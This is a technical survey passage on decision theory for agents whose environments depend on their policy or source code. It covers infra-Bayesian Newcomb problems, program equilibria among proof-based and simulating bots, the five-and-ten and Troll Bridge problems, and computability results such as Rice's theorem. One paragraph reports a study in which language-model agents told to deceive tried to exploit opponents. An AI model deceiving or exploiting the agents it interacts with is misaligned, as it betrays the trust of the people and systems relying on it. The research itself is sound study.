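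The theorem assumes that the agent already has the right hypothesis. Appel and Kosoy call this "cheating, in a sense", and find it much more interesting to ask whether an agent could learn the structure of such a problem by facing it repeatedly.

### Repeated problems

Brittany Gelb addresses that question in *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* (2025), a five-part introduction. The last part, *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism*, models an agent that faces the same problem over many episodes. A hidden state contains the predicted policy and the observations so far. At the start of each episode, the predicted policy could be any policy. If the agent acts as predicted, the episode continues according to the rules of the problem. If it doesn't, the model has no next state, and the probability of that branch disappears. Gelb interprets the missing probability as the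 probability of a logical contradiction.

The agent minimises its largest expected loss, on a scale from 0 for the best result to 1 for the worst. Missing probability adds no loss, so a contradiction counts as the best possible result and not as an infinitely good one. In counterfactual mugging, getting $10,000 is a loss of 0, getting nothing is a loss of about 0.99, and paying $100 is a loss of 1:

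| Agent's policy | Predicted "pay" | Predicted "refuse" | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0.5 | 0.495 | 0.5 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The agent still pays, though for a paying agent the correct prediction is only slightly worse than the wrong one.

The weaker reward matters more when the agent rarely gets a chance to refute a prediction. In Gelb's noisy version of the transparent boxes, the predictor fills the second box with probability ε if it expects the agent to take both boxes when they are full. In a single episode, the best policy, taking only the second box when it is full, has no advantage over always taking both. For either policy, the worst prediction is that the agent always takes both, and the expected loss is about 1 − ε. Over n episodes, the best policy fails to refute this prediction with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, which for ε = 1% is 37% after 100 episodes and about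 0.004% after 1,000. With enough episodes, this policy is again the best in the model, as it would have been in a single episode with an infinite reward.

Gelb proves that for every pseudocausal problem, the lowest achievable loss in the model converges to the lowest achievable loss in the real problem. In the limit where the agent cares equally about all episodes, policies that are optimal in the model are also optimal in the real problem. To do nearly as well as the best policy in Newcomb's problem, a learner that includes this model among its hypotheses must therefore end up taking one box. Value-based learners, by contrast, can settle only on ratifiable policies such as taking both boxes. The theorem doesn't provide a learning algorithm.

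### A working agent

Aryal and colleagues wrote what they describe as the first proof-of-concept infra-Bayesian reinforcement learner. It handles problems with no changing state and a finite number of outcomes. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the first box holds 1 and the second holds 10 when full. If the agent takes only the second box with probability p, a predictor with accuracy α expects this with probability:

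```
q = p(2α − 1) + (1 − α)
```

The expected reward is 10q + (1 − p), which changes by 20α − 11 as p goes from 0 to 1. Taking one box is therefore better if α is above 0.55, and taking both is better if it is below. At 0.55, every policy is worth 5.5. The program compares a list of values for p, and in simulations it consistently chose the best one.

This result shows that the program calculates correctly, but not that it can discover a predictor. Aryal and colleagues give the agent the complete table of rewards and the predictor's accuracy, and state that there is "nothing to be learned". The program's beliefs also take the policy as an explicit input, so it doesn't need Nirvana to represent the predictor. Any agent that maximised the same formula over p would make the same choices. Aryal and colleagues also report optimal behaviour in Asymmetric Death in Damascus and the coordination game,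 and some of that behaviour requires randomising.

### Is infinite reward just a device?

Newcomb's problem includes no infinite reward. A sceptic might say that Appel and Kosoy add one only to make the agent ignore certain cases, and that excluding those cases directly would be simpler.

Kosoy conceded on AXRP that the idea began as ad hoc, but gave two arguments for it. The first is that the agent will never observe anything that conflicts with the assumption, because a good predictor is never wrong. The second is that the infinite reward has a natural interpretation. If an event is impossible under a hypothesis, the set of distributions over what follows is empty. Adding members to a set can only lower its minimum, so the minimum of an empty set is, by convention, infinite. According to a later note on Appel and Kosoy's introduction, Nirvana has gone from a "weird hack that happens to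 work" to something that follows from the most elegant form of the mathematics. Gelb's version doesn't use infinite rewards.

Another method would be to rule out every case in which the prediction differs from the policy. This would work for transparent boxes with a perfect predictor, where Nirvana fails, but it would require comparing the prediction with the agent's entire policy, including choices the agent never makes. A set of ordinary environments is enough for Nirvana because it compares the prediction only with the agent's actions.

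The sceptic still has a point about problems that the designer has fully described, because the recommendation to take one box follows from the hypothesis that refuted predictions are impossible, and someone has to supply that hypothesis. The case for the method is stronger in learning, where a learner can test hypotheses about actions and observations without being told that anything is predicting it.

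### Is worst-case choice too cautious?

An agent that always plans for the worst case may lose a lot of reward when its environment is not that bad. In the example with two levers, it keeps pulling the second lever even if the first has given rewards more often for a long time. Aryal and colleagues defend this behavior because the unknown mechanism might be making the first lever look attractive in order to exploit the agent later.

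In another experiment, they measured how much reward an agent loses by being cautious. One lever gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. The better lever sometimes makes the agent lose 1,000 in a "risky" world, but never in a "safe" one. The infra-Bayesian agent has Knightian uncertainty about which kind of world it is in, while the Bayesian agent gives each kind a probability. *Regret* is the expected reward an agent loses compared with the best policy for the true world.

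| Worlds that are risky | Bayesian's probability of a risky world | Median regret, Bayesian | Median regret, infra-Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| 99% | 1% | 609.6 | 9.6 |
| 1% | 1% | 0.4 | 39.6 |

These figures are for a Bayesian agent that always takes the action with the highest expected reward. Caution protects the agent from a badly wrong prior, but it leads to high regret in a mostly safe world. Each pull of the worse lever there adds 0.4 to the regret, so a regret of 39.6 amounts to 99 such pulls, compared with one for the Bayesian agent.

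Appel and Kosoy reply that the worst-case value is a guaranteed minimum, and that the agent will do better if nothing is working against it. The agent's caution also depends on which sets of distributions it uses as hypotheses. A narrower set has a less severe worst case, and an agent with several sets can learn that a narrow one fits. But if the set is too wide, maximizing the guaranteed minimum can lead the agent to choose badly, as it did with the 99 pulls.

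In a pseudocausal problem with a single known rule for the predictor, planning for the worst case doesn't reduce the agent's payoff, because the worst case for the best policy is a correct prediction. With transparent boxes and a perfect predictor, it can cost the agent $999,000, because the agent guards against a mistake that the predictor never makes.

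## Environments that read the agent's code

In some environments, two programs with the same policy can earn different rewards. The environment may penalize a program for the memory it uses, inspect one of its settings, overwrite part of it, or show its text to an opponent. By contrast, a predictor that fills a box according to what an agent would do treats all programs with the same policy alike.

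### Charging for computation

Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass study games in which each player chooses a program and the payoff depends partly on the resources the program uses. In one of their examples, a player sees a large number and can either say whether it is prime or decline to answer. A right answer earns $10, a wrong answer loses $10, and declining earns $1. If computation is free, always answering correctly is the best policy. If working out the answer costs more than $9, declining is better. Two programs that always answer correctly have the same policy, but the faster one earns more after computation costs.

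Such charges can remove an equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is for both players to randomise evenly. Suppose the charge is slightly higher for a program that randomises than for one that always makes the same move. Against an opponent who randomises evenly, every move does equally well, so a player should switch to the program with the lower charge. But a program that always makes the same move is easy to beat, so no pair of programs is an equilibrium.

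Charging programs for memory can also make cooperation stable. Two players who know that their prisoner's dilemma will last 100 rounds have a reason to defect in the last round, therefore also in the one before it, and so on back to the first. But a program has to count the rounds to identify the last one. If the charge for the memory this takes is greater than the gain from one defection, the program "tit for tat", which cooperates at first and then copies the other player's previous move, can be a best reply to itself.

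Russell and Subramanian instead fix a machine and look for the program that does best on it, which they call *bounded optimal*. Suppose a machine sorts parcels. A careful program takes three seconds per parcel and is right 99% of the time, while a quick one takes one second and is right 90% of the time. In a minute, the careful program sorts about 20 parcels correctly and the quick one sorts 54. If there are always more parcels waiting and mistakes do little harm, the quick program is better.

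An environment can impose deadlines like this without depending on the agent's code. Russell and Subramanian treat a delay as part of an agent's behaviour, so the environment only has to respond to which actions arrive and when. Charging for memory or electricity does require the environment to depend on the code, because the charge can differ between two programs that take the same actions at the same times.

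### Reading a setting

The learning-rate environment of Alexander and colleagues rewards an agent for acting as a copy with half its learning rate would. A program whose rate is 0 always gets full marks, because half of 0 is 0 and the copy is identical. When a program that does learn changes how it learns, the copy changes too. If the program lowers its rate from 0.2 to 0.1, the environment compares it with a copy at 0.05. If it keeps the same rate but adds a rule that slows its learning, the copy has the same rule and learns even more slowly. The program and its copy can still agree on most turns, since different estimates often lead to the same action.

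Alexander and colleagues suggest that such an environment can give agents an incentive to learn about their own internal mechanisms. But a high score doesn't require this knowledge, because a program that always takes the same action also gets the maximum score, whatever its learning rate. Instead of reading the learning rate, an environment could test how many rewards it takes to change the agent's choice. It would then treat programs with the same policy alike.

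### Programs that run inside the world

In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), Orseau and Ring let the environment itself run the agent's program. The environment can then change the program, and its limits on time and memory apply to the agent. One way to write this is to add the next program to the environment's output:

```
(next percept, next program) ~ μ( · | current program, h)
```

Suppose the environment replaces any program that contains a comment with one that never presses the lamp's button. Two programs that start with the same policy may then act differently from the second step on if only one contains a comment, because the environment has replaced that one.

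But the text of an agent's program doesn't always matter when the agent runs inside the world. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* considers agents that exist as patterns in worlds such as Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black or white cells. Each cell's next state depends on its current state and those of its eight neighbours. Patterns in the grid can carry out any computation. An agent occupies a finite region, with separate cells for its inputs, outputs and internal state.

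In k steps, only cells within a distance of k can affect a given cell. The paper proves that the agent is equivalent to an ordinary agent with a memory, interacting with a world it only partly observes, if for some k its input cells are the only outside cells that can affect its internal state within k steps. This condition fails if another pattern can run into the agent's memory from the side.

### Programs that play games with each other

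In a *program game*, each player submits a program, and each program receives the other's source code before it chooses an action. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, uses a prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Defect | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each player's environment consists of the payoffs and the opponent's program, so its grade depends on how the opponent's program uses the text it receives. A program's policy is now its response to every program it might be paired with. A *program equilibrium* is a pair of programs where neither player could do better by submitting a different program.

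Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term "program equilibrium" in 2004. He also described a program, already found by several others, that cooperates if the opponent's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls it CliqueBot. If both players submit CliqueBot, each gets 3. If only one does, CliqueBot defects and the other player gets at most 1.

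The same trick can support many other outcomes, including unequal ones. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) restates Tennenholtz's theorem that players can reach any payoffs their independent strategies can produce, as long as each player gets at least the amount that the others can't stop them from getting. In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), Oesterheld gives the example of one player who always cooperates while the other cooperates only 60% of the time. With the payoffs above, they get 1.8 and 3.4 on average. The first player accepts this because any other program would get them at most 1.

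CliqueBot is fragile, since two versions will defect against each other if one has an extra space or is written as "if the texts differ, defect; otherwise cooperate". These versions don't have quite the same policy, though, because each cooperates only with its own text. A cleaner test is to add a comment to CliqueBot but have the new program still compare opponents with the *original* text. The new program then responds to every opponent as the original does. But the original cooperates with itself and defects against the new program, so as an opponent, the original is a code-dependent environment.

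### Cooperation by proof

Barasz and colleagues study a more flexible program, FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it and otherwise defects. It looks for proofs in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms about whole numbers that can also express facts about programs. As long as these axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

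It is harder to see what two FairBots do when they meet. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other does, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection both seem consistent. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, gives the answer. It says that if the axioms prove "if P is provable, then P is true", they also prove P. Write □P for "P is provable", and let A and B be the statements that the first and second FairBots cooperate:

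1. By the definitions of the two programs, □B → A and □A → B.
2. If "A and B" is provable, then A and B are each provable, so by step 1 both are true. This gives □(A and B) → (A and B).
3. By Löb's theorem, "A and B" is provable.
4. Both searches therefore succeed, and both programs cooperate.

The proof doesn't require the two programs' source code to match, so it works even for FairBots written in different programming languages. No real program can search through every possible proof, but a FairBot that considers only proofs up to a certain length also cooperates with itself if the limit is high enough.

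The outcome depends on which action the program tries to prove. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) compares a length-limited FairBot, called DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), with CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. But with a high enough limit, two CupodBots defect against each other, because each looks for a proof that the other defects and, by Löb's theorem, such a proof exists.

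Duclaux and colleagues solved, for their proof system, the open problem of what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot. The system treats the two actions symmetrically, so swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof gives another proof of the same length. The same swap turns each bot into the other and reverses the action each one takes, so the two must take opposite actions when they meet. Since DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, it defects and CupodBot cooperates. A computer has checked the proof of this result.

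### Should a program exploit an unconditional cooperator?

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone, so it gets 3 when it could have had 4 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore define PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects. For this second proof, PrudentBot may assume that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Without that assumption, it couldn't rule out that FairBot finds a proof that DefectBot cooperates. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but defects against CooperateBot.

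PrudentBot's decision thus depends on what its opponent would do in a game that the opponent isn't playing. Barasz and colleagues prove that some check of this kind is necessary. A proof-based program that considers only how its opponent would act towards it can't cooperate with FairBot and also defect against CooperateBot, because both provably cooperate with any program that provably cooperates with them.

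They defend exploiting CooperateBot with the example of a person with a cold. The virus could have mutated into something much worse, so one could say it has "cooperated", but nobody would return the favour by infecting their friends. Oesterheld is less sure, and pointed out to Filan that the opponent's author may have chosen at random from a ladder of programs. CooperateBot is at the bottom, and each program above it cooperates only with those that cooperate with the program one rung down. Defecting against CooperateBot then gains 1 if the opponent is CooperateBot, but loses 3 if it is the program one rung up.

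### Cooperation by simulation

A program could also run its opponent and copy the result, but two such programs would go on simulating each other forever. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solves this problem with a small probability ε of cooperating outright:

```
with probability ε:   cooperate
otherwise:            run the opponent against this program
                      and copy its action
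```

When two of these programs meet, each run ends the chain with probability ε, so there are (1 − ε)/ε simulations on average, or 99 if ε = 0.01. The last program in the chain cooperates, the program simulating it does the same, and so on back to the start.

To see why cooperating is the best reply, suppose that the opponent cooperates with probability q. In the payoff table, defecting always adds 1 to a player's own payoff, and the other player's cooperation always adds 3. The simulating program cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)q, so the opponent's expected payoff is:

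```
V(q) = (1 − q) + 3(ε + (1 − ε)q) = 1 + 3ε + (2 − 3ε)q
```

This increases with q as long as ε is below 2/3. Apart from the ε, the opponent faces Newcomb's problem with a predictor that runs the policy once, where the first box holds 1 and the second holds 3 when full. The simulating program needs its opponent's source code to run it, but responds only to the resulting action, so the opponent's environment is policy-dependent. The simulating program can also handle opponents such as large neural networks, about which it may be impossible to prove anything useful.

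Simulation is harder with three players, because a program that simulates each of its two opponents with probability 1 − ε starts 2 − 2ε further simulations on average, and for small ε the number of simulations can grow without limit. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers, which determines how many rounds each one simulates. Each simulated program gets a shortened list, so it has fewer rounds left to simulate. With shared random numbers, the players can reach any payoffs that give each player strictly more than the others could hold that player to. Without them, simulation can't support every outcome that comparing the programs' texts can.

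Cooper and colleagues say that simulation-based programs do not distinguish between programs that act the same. But the version with shared random numbers also checks whether a simulated program has accessed its own private random numbers, because no procedure can always tell whether a program's action depends on them. A program that reads a private random number and ignores it has the same policy as one that never reads it, but the check flags only the first, so this version is, strictly speaking, code-dependent.

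### Which programs need the text?

Oesterheld shows that the simulating program, FairBot and PrudentBot all cooperate with one another, even though they work in different ways. This requires a version of PrudentBot that accepts an opponent that defects against DefectBot with probability 1 − ε, since the simulating program sometimes cooperates outright. CliqueBot defects against all three programs, and they defect against it.

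| Program | Facing a copy with trivial changes | Facing CooperateBot | Responds to |
|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | defects | defects | the opponent's text |
| FairBot | cooperates | cooperates | what it can prove about the opponent's action |
| PrudentBot | cooperates | defects | the same, plus the opponent's action against DefectBot |
| Simulating program | cooperates | cooperates | the result of running the opponent |

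With no limit on proof length, FairBot and PrudentBot treat any two provably equivalent opponents alike. With a limit, their actions can also depend on how the opponent's code is written. A length-limited FairBot may cooperate with a one-line program but defect against a program that does the same thing in a million tangled lines, because any proof that the longer program cooperates exceeds the limit.

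A program may also have access to only part of its opponent's code. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program a probability distribution over the programs it might be facing. If players can always replace their program with one that looks the same to the opponent but takes any action they choose, the only stable outcomes without randomising are those of the original game, which in the prisoner's dilemma means mutual defection. In their experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, stable outcomes included more cooperation when transparency was increased.

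### Language models as readers of code

For years, programs were bad at reading each other's source code. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which the top three finishers ignored their opponents' code and played randomly. Language models can read code much better than those programs could, though the way it is written can still influence them.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave language models the code of 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 87.6% of the time on the original code and 84.2% of the time when meaningless strings replaced the names of variables and functions. With the same change, a weaker model that answered without reasoning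 first, Qwen 2.5 Coder, dropped from 68.5% to 49.8%. Renaming variables and functions doesn't change what a program does, so an opponent that relies on a language model's reading of the code is code-dependent whenever the new names change the model's answer.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had agents based on the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. Over ten rounds, each agent read its opponent's previous program and could then rewrite its own. Some agents had instructions to deceive when this would help them. These agents tried to exploit their opponents more often than the others did, but didn't score much higher.

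In Glass, each strategy is a short document in ordinary language rather than a program. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads two of these documents and decides whether the first player splits a sum of money equally or keeps it all. "Mirror", which shares with exactly those players that would share with it, won a tournament of nine strategies. The strategy that always shares and the one that always takes finished in the last two places.

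Glass also wants to distinguish strategies that respond to behaviour from those that respond to wording. Glass defines a strategy as responding to behaviour if it treats "behaviourally equivalent" strategies alike. But two strategies count as equivalent only if every strategy in the tournament treats them alike, so every strategy meets the definition. A more useful test would count two strategies as equivalent if they make the same decisions, regardless of how others treat them. "Conditional cooperator" and "Intelligence" made the same decision about every player in the tournament, but a third strategy, "Cooperation coalition", shared with "Conditional cooperator" and took from "Intelligence". The model may have been responding to their wording, or to how they would treat players outside this group of nine.

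### When the agent can simulate its predictor

More computing power can leave an agent worse off. In a version of Newcomb's problem that Gary Drescher proposed in 2010, the predictor has limited computing power and relies on a general understanding of how the agent makes decisions, while the agent can simulate the predictor completely. If the agent works out what the predictor has done before choosing, it takes both boxes, because that earns $1,000 more whatever the predictor did. The predictor can foresee this without running the agent, so it leaves the second box empty. A weaker agent that couldn't simulate the predictor might have taken one box and received the million.

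This environment can be code-dependent, because some programs may be harder to predict than others. A one-line program that takes one box is easy to predict. Another program might simulate the predictor at length, ignore the result and then take one box. Both programs have the same policy, but the predictor might be unable to predict the second.

### The five-and-ten problem

An agent can also go wrong when there is no predictor. In the *five-and-ten problem*, it can take either $5 or $10. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), show how an agent that knows its own source code can end up taking the $5.

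The agent searches for proofs about what each action would earn. If it finds a proof that taking the $5 earns more, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets $0".

1. Suppose P is provable. An agent that searches for long enough finds the proof and takes the $5.
2. The first half of P is then true, because the agent gets $5. The second half is also true, because in logic an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false, and the agent doesn't take the $10.
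3. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent's axioms are strong enough to prove this, so by Löb's theorem they also prove P.
4. The agent finds the proof of P and takes the $5.

The environment is action-dependent, since it pays any program $5 for one action and $10 for the other. The problem comes from how the agent reasons about its own code. To predict what taking the $10 would cause, it works out what follows logically from the statement that it takes the $10, and if that statement is false, anything follows from it.

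The agent could search for proofs about what the two actions earn, starting with the shortest, and stop at the first one it finds. This works in the simple case because a proof that taking the $10 earns $10 is very short. But Demski and Garrabrant point out that in a more complicated world, proofs of what the actions really earn get longer, while the misleading proof can stay short.

Making the agent slightly uncertain about what it will do isn't a reliable solution either. An agent that believes it would turn right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits may expect turning right to go badly, because it would be broken. Forcing the agent to try each action occasionally gives it evidence about each one, but this evidence can also mislead it. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone applying to be a security guard, whose interviewer can read the applicant's source code. A rare, random theft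 might go unpunished because the interviewer couldn't have predicted it. The applicant might conclude that stealing is a good policy, but the interviewer would never hire someone with that policy.

### Troll Bridge

Demski has also written about *Troll Bridge*, which he credits to Sam Eisenstat. An agent gets 10 for crossing a bridge safely, 0 for staying put, and −10 if a troll blows up the bridge. The troll does this if the agent crosses for a bad reason. In the formal version, the troll does it if the agent crosses and Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. Mathematicians are confident that Peano arithmetic is consistent, so the agent should cross.

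Suppose the agent crosses only if it can prove in Peano arithmetic that crossing is worth 10. Let Q be the statement "if the agent crosses, it gets −10".

1. Suppose Q is provable and the agent crosses anyway. It must have found a proof that crossing is worth 10.
2. Together with Q, this proves that the agent doesn't cross. But the axioms can also verify the steps of the computation that led it to cross, so they prove that it does.
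3. The axioms are therefore inconsistent, and the troll blows up the bridge. So if Q is provable, Q is true.
4. By Löb's theorem, Q is provable. The agent can't also prove that crossing is worth 10 unless arithmetic is inconsistent, so it stays put.

The formal version is action-dependent because the outcome depends only on whether the agent crosses and on a fixed mathematical fact. A troll that examined the agent's reasons would be code-dependent, since two programs might both cross, one for a good reason and the other for a bad one.

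### Which problems are fair?

Any decision theory does badly against someone who punishes agents for using it. Yudkowsky and Soares call such problems unfair and exclude them, which roughly limits fair problems to those that depend on nothing about the agent beyond its policy.

Without some restriction on opponents, no program can do best against all of them. Barasz and colleagues note that for any program X, someone could write an opponent that cooperates with every program except X. Requiring opponents to respond only to behaviour doesn't solve the problem. Barasz and colleagues also show that if two of their proof-based programs ever act differently towards another such program, then some proof-based program cooperates with one of the two and defects against the other. One such program is TrollBot, which cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot. TrollBot responds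 only to behaviour, but it rewards cooperating with DefectBot, which lowers a program's payoff in most other games.

Yudkowsky and Soares suggest allowing an outcome to depend only on how the agent behaves in the problem at hand, which would exclude TrollBot. But this would also exclude PrudentBot as an opponent, since PrudentBot too considers what a program would do against DefectBot. Oesterheld told Filan that most people probably agree that outcomes should depend on behaviour, but that he doesn't think this is enough.

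Critics such as William MacAskill and Wolfgang Schwarz also question whether "same behaviour" and "same algorithm" are well defined. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly where an ordinary one would not. If the sign means "negative" there, the two calculators run different algorithms. If it means "positive", they run the same algorithm in different notation, and nothing inside the calculators determines which meaning is right.

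Specifying a problem's inputs and outputs removes much of this ambiguity about behaviour, but some choices remain. Suppose the prime-number game penalises programs for the time they take. If only the answers count as behaviour, two programs that give the same answers at different speeds behave identically but get different scores, so the game is unfair. If the delay also counts as behaviour, as it does for Russell and Subramanian, the game is fair.

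MacAskill's objection is more serious for functional decision theory itself. An outside observer can say how the contents of Newcomb's second box vary with the agent's policy without deciding whether the predictor runs the agent's algorithm. But an agent using functional decision theory has to work out what else would be different if its decision function gave a different output. This requires knowing which other physical processes compute the same function, and MacAskill argues that there may be no fact about which ones do.

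## When reading the code reveals no more than the policy

An environment that holds the agent's program can run it on chosen histories or read its code. Running the program reveals the policy one response at a time, but reading the code might reveal more, since a few lines determine the agent's responses to infinitely many histories. *Semantics vs. Syntax vs. Computations* (Royer, 1994) calls running the program black-box access and reading its code glass-box access. A procedure that uses only a program's responses automatically treats behaviourally equal programs alike, but it is very hard to tell whether a procedure that reads code does.

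A policy-dependent environment must treat programs that behave identically the same way, even if it has access to their source code. Under fairly broad conditions, reading the code gives it no advantage over test runs, because it can't respond to facts about the policy that no finite number of test runs could establish.

### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem, from 1953, applies to properties of what a program computes, such as "takes only the second box", rather than properties of its text. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it has the property. Suppose a checker could always determine whether a program takes only the second box in Newcomb's problem. For any computation C, we can write a program that first carries out C and then takes only the second box. This program takes only the second box exactly if C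 finishes, so the checker could determine whether any given computation finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. A similar construction works for every other such property.

But the proof relies on programs that might never answer. If every agent is sure to answer, a predictor can run an agent's program once to find out whether the agent takes one box.

### The continuity theorem

A function is *total* if it gives an answer for every input. Georg Kreisel, Daniel Lacombe and Joseph Shoenfield published a theorem about programs for total functions in 1957, and Grigori Tseitin independently proved a more general version. To apply it here, number all possible histories 0, 1, 2 and so on. Let E be a computable procedure that takes a program and a history and returns a percept. Suppose that E always returns a percept when the program computes a total function, and that it returns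 the same percept for behaviourally equal programs. In the form given by Moschovakis, in *Kleene's Amazing Second Recursion Theorem*, the theorem has two parts:

- For each total program p and history h, there is a number n such that every computable policy that matches p on the first n histories gets the same percept at h. A procedure can calculate n from p and h.
- A machine that can't see p, but can ask what p does after any history, can compute the same percept.

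One can therefore replace an environment like E with one that queries the policy a finite number of times before each percept. The number of queries may depend on the policy.

For example, Appel and Kosoy's continuity condition excludes an Omega that fills today's box only if the agent would take one box on every future day. The theorem shows that no program could act as this Omega, even with the agent's source code and unlimited time. For every n, some agent takes one box throughout the first n histories and both boxes on a later day. Their condition is still stronger than the theorem's conclusion, because it requires a single n that works for all policies.

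The proof of the first part uses programs that refer to their own text, which a 1938 theorem by Stephen Kleene allows. Suppose E gives a reward of either 0 or 1 at some history, and let f be a computable policy. A policy is *eventually idle* if it waits after all but finitely many histories.

1. Take any computable policy g and any number k. Write a program that acts as g on the first k histories. On each later history, number x, it runs E on its own text for x steps. It waits if E has returned g's reward by then, and otherwise acts as g. E must return g's reward at some point, because otherwise the program would always act as g and E would have to reward it accordingly. The program's policy is therefore eventually idle, matches g on the first k histories and gets g's reward.
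2. Write another program, q. On history number x, it runs E on q's text for x steps, and acts as f if E has not yet returned f's reward. As in step 1, E must return f's reward at some point, say after n steps. From history n on, q searches for an eventually idle policy that matches f on the first n histories but gets the other reward, and acts as the first one it finds.
3. Suppose some computable policy matched f on the first n histories but got the other reward. By step 1, some eventually idle policy would do the same, so q would find one and compute it. But E has given q the reward for f, which is the wrong one for that policy. So no such policy exists, and n is the number that the theorem promises.

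### What the theorem requires

The agents must always return an output, because otherwise Rice's theorem rules out deciding any nontrivial property of their behaviour. An environment that may fail to return an output can still use queries instead of reading the code, but it might need to make several at once. Moschovakis gives the example of an operation that returns 1 if a program returns an output on at least one of two inputs. A machine that made one query and waited for the result might wait forever, even if the other query would have returned an output.

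The outputs must also be discrete, like whole numbers. Tseitin's version extends the result to real numbers, where finitely many queries are enough for any desired accuracy. It also covers agents whose programs calculate action probabilities to any desired accuracy. For such agents, no program could implement Halpern's predictor, which moves the money when the probability of picking red is exactly 1. A program could if agents had to state their probabilities as exact fractions.

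Finally, every total computable program must be allowed as an agent. *A Rice-like theorem for primitive recursive functions* (Hoyrup, 2015) shows that the result fails if agents have to be written in a restricted language in which every program halts, such as one where each loop must fix its number of repetitions before it starts. A computer can produce a numbered list of all the programs in such a language.

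In a simple case of Hoyrup's construction, an environment gives a reward of 1 if, for every n, at least one of the first n programs on the list responds to the first n histories as the agent does. If the agent is program 7, the condition holds for every n from 7 on, because program 7 is among the first n programs. The environment therefore only has to check n = 1 to 6.

An environment that can only make queries can't check the condition. Suppose it has asked for the responses to the first 10 histories, and all of them match program 1, whose policy meets the condition. With two actions, there are 1,024 ways to respond to the next 10 histories, and the first 20 programs on the list can produce at most 20 of them. So the agent might still violate the condition, and the same is true after any larger number of queries. The proof of the continuity theorem doesn't apply because the self-referring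 programs it uses can't be written in the restricted language.

Restricting the agents' policies doesn't cause this problem by itself. According to *Effective operations in a general setting*, the theorem also holds for smaller sets of functions that have a "recursively dense base", roughly a computable list of members such that, for any function in the set, some member of the list matches it for as long as required. This requires the environment to accept every program for those functions, in an unrestricted language.

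### What else a program reveals

In Hoyrup's example, the environment used the program's number only as an upper limit on what it had to check. Hoyrup and Rojas (2017), in *On the Information Carried by Programs About the Objects they Compute*, prove a similar result for a wide range of tasks. For these tasks, a program for a policy reveals nothing useful except the policy itself and an upper bound on the policy's *Kolmogorov complexity*. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that computes it, so the length of any program for the policy is an upper bound.

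The bound matters for checks that may go on forever. Suppose an environment pays a bonus at some point if the agent passes a test, and never pays if it fails. Call a number n *compressible* if a program shorter than log₂ n bits computes it. The agent faces a button every day, and it passes if it would never press the button or would first press it on a day with a compressible number. (Richard Friedberg found the first example of this kind in 1958.)

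An environment that can only query the agent can never safely reward an agent that never presses, because the first press might still come on an incompressible day. But suppose the environment is also given that the agent's program is 100 bits long and that a 120-bit program can run it and output the day of the first press. If the agent would not press in the first 2¹²⁰ days, the environment can safely reward it. Either the agent never presses, or it first presses on a day n with log₂ n above 120, which is compressible because a 120-bit program computes it. If the agent would press earlier, the environment searches for a short enough program that outputs that day, and rewards the agent if it finds one.

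A bound on complexity is enough for any test of this kind. Let f be a policy that passes the test, and let g be any other policy. A program can run the test on its own text, acting as f until the test accepts and as g from then on. The test must accept after some number of steps n, because otherwise the program would compute f, which passes. If g matches f on the first n histories, the program computes g, so g passes. This n depends on g, and there may be no single n that works for every g. But only finitely many policies have programs below a given length. If N is the largest of their values of n, any of these policies that matches f on the first N histories passes.

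An environment that gives such a bonus may still depend on the code, because the code can affect when the bonus arrives. Two programs with the same behaviour either both get the bonus or both miss it, but the longer program may get it later. If the date depended only on the policy, the continuity theorem would apply to each day's reward, and queries alone would be enough.

Having a program for a policy is different from knowing the policy and a bound on its complexity. With the policy and the bound, one can list all programs up to the given length and discard each one found to contradict the policy. Guesses based on the remaining programs will eventually be right and stay right, but there is no general way to tell when this has happened. Hoyrup and Rojas also found tasks with more complicated outputs where a program is strictly more useful than a policy and a bound. Their example involves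 programs that might not always answer, and they leave open whether a program can also be strictly more useful when all programs always answer.

### The cost of asking

The continuity theorem does not account for how long the queries take. If histories have a maximum length and there are finitely many percepts and actions, an environment can in principle query the entire policy. But even with two actions, two percepts and ten steps, there are 699,050 histories to query.

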